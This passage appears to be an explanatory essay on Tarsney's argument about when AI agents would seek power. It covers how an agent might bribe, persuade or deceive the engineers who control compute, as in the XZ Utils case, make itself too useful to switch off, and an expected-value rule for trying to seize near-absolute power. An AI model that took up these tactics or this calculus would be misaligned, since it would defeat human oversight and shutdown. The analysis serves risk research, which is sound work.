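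How long an AI agent would need people's cooperation depends on how well machines learn to make and repair other machines. Control over electricity and chips protects people only if they notice a danger in time and agree to act on it. An agent might pay the engineers who run these systems, persuade them or hide its aim from them, as Jia Tan did with the developers of XZ Utils. It could also make itself so useful to a government that nobody wanted to switch it off.

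Other governments and companies would have their own compute, and many would resist an agent that tried to take control. An agent that had replaced all its workers would still have to defeat these rivals or reach agreements with them. It would be much like a player of the board game Diplomacy, who commands a loyal army but can seldom win without allies.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney showed that we can't always tell which of two positions gives an agent more power without knowing its goal. But he thinks this matters less if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No real agent could have absolute power, but one that could come close would want to for nearly the same reasons. Even if its existing influence were useless for its goal, that much power would let it get what it wanted.

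Tarsney adds that an agent might still not try if it expected to do very well without such power, or if trying would cost it a great deal. Suppose near-absolute power would give any agent a 99 percent chance of reaching its goal, while an agent that tried for it and failed would have no chance at all. An agent that cares only about its goal should try if

chance of gaining power × 0.99 > chance of reaching the goal without trying

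| Chance of gaining power | Agents that should try |
|---|---|
| 10% | Those with less than a 9.9% chance otherwise |
| 50% | Those with less than a 49.5% chance otherwise |
| 95% | Those with less than a 94% chance otherwise |

When the chance of gaining power is only 10 percent, whether an agent should try depends heavily on its goal. An agent that wants a clinic the town will probably build anyway should not try, but one that wants something people would never allow has little to lose by trying. At 95 percent, both might try, and an observer could predict this without knowing much about either goal.

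In a world of many powers, like the present one, even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, so Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may tell us relatively little about what agents will do. He also notes that when agents want different things and won't give way, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it. An agent that wanted a shipping company would have to win over or weaken the shareholders, harbour authorities and rival firms that could stop it. It could mostly ignore them if it wanted to improve public health instead.
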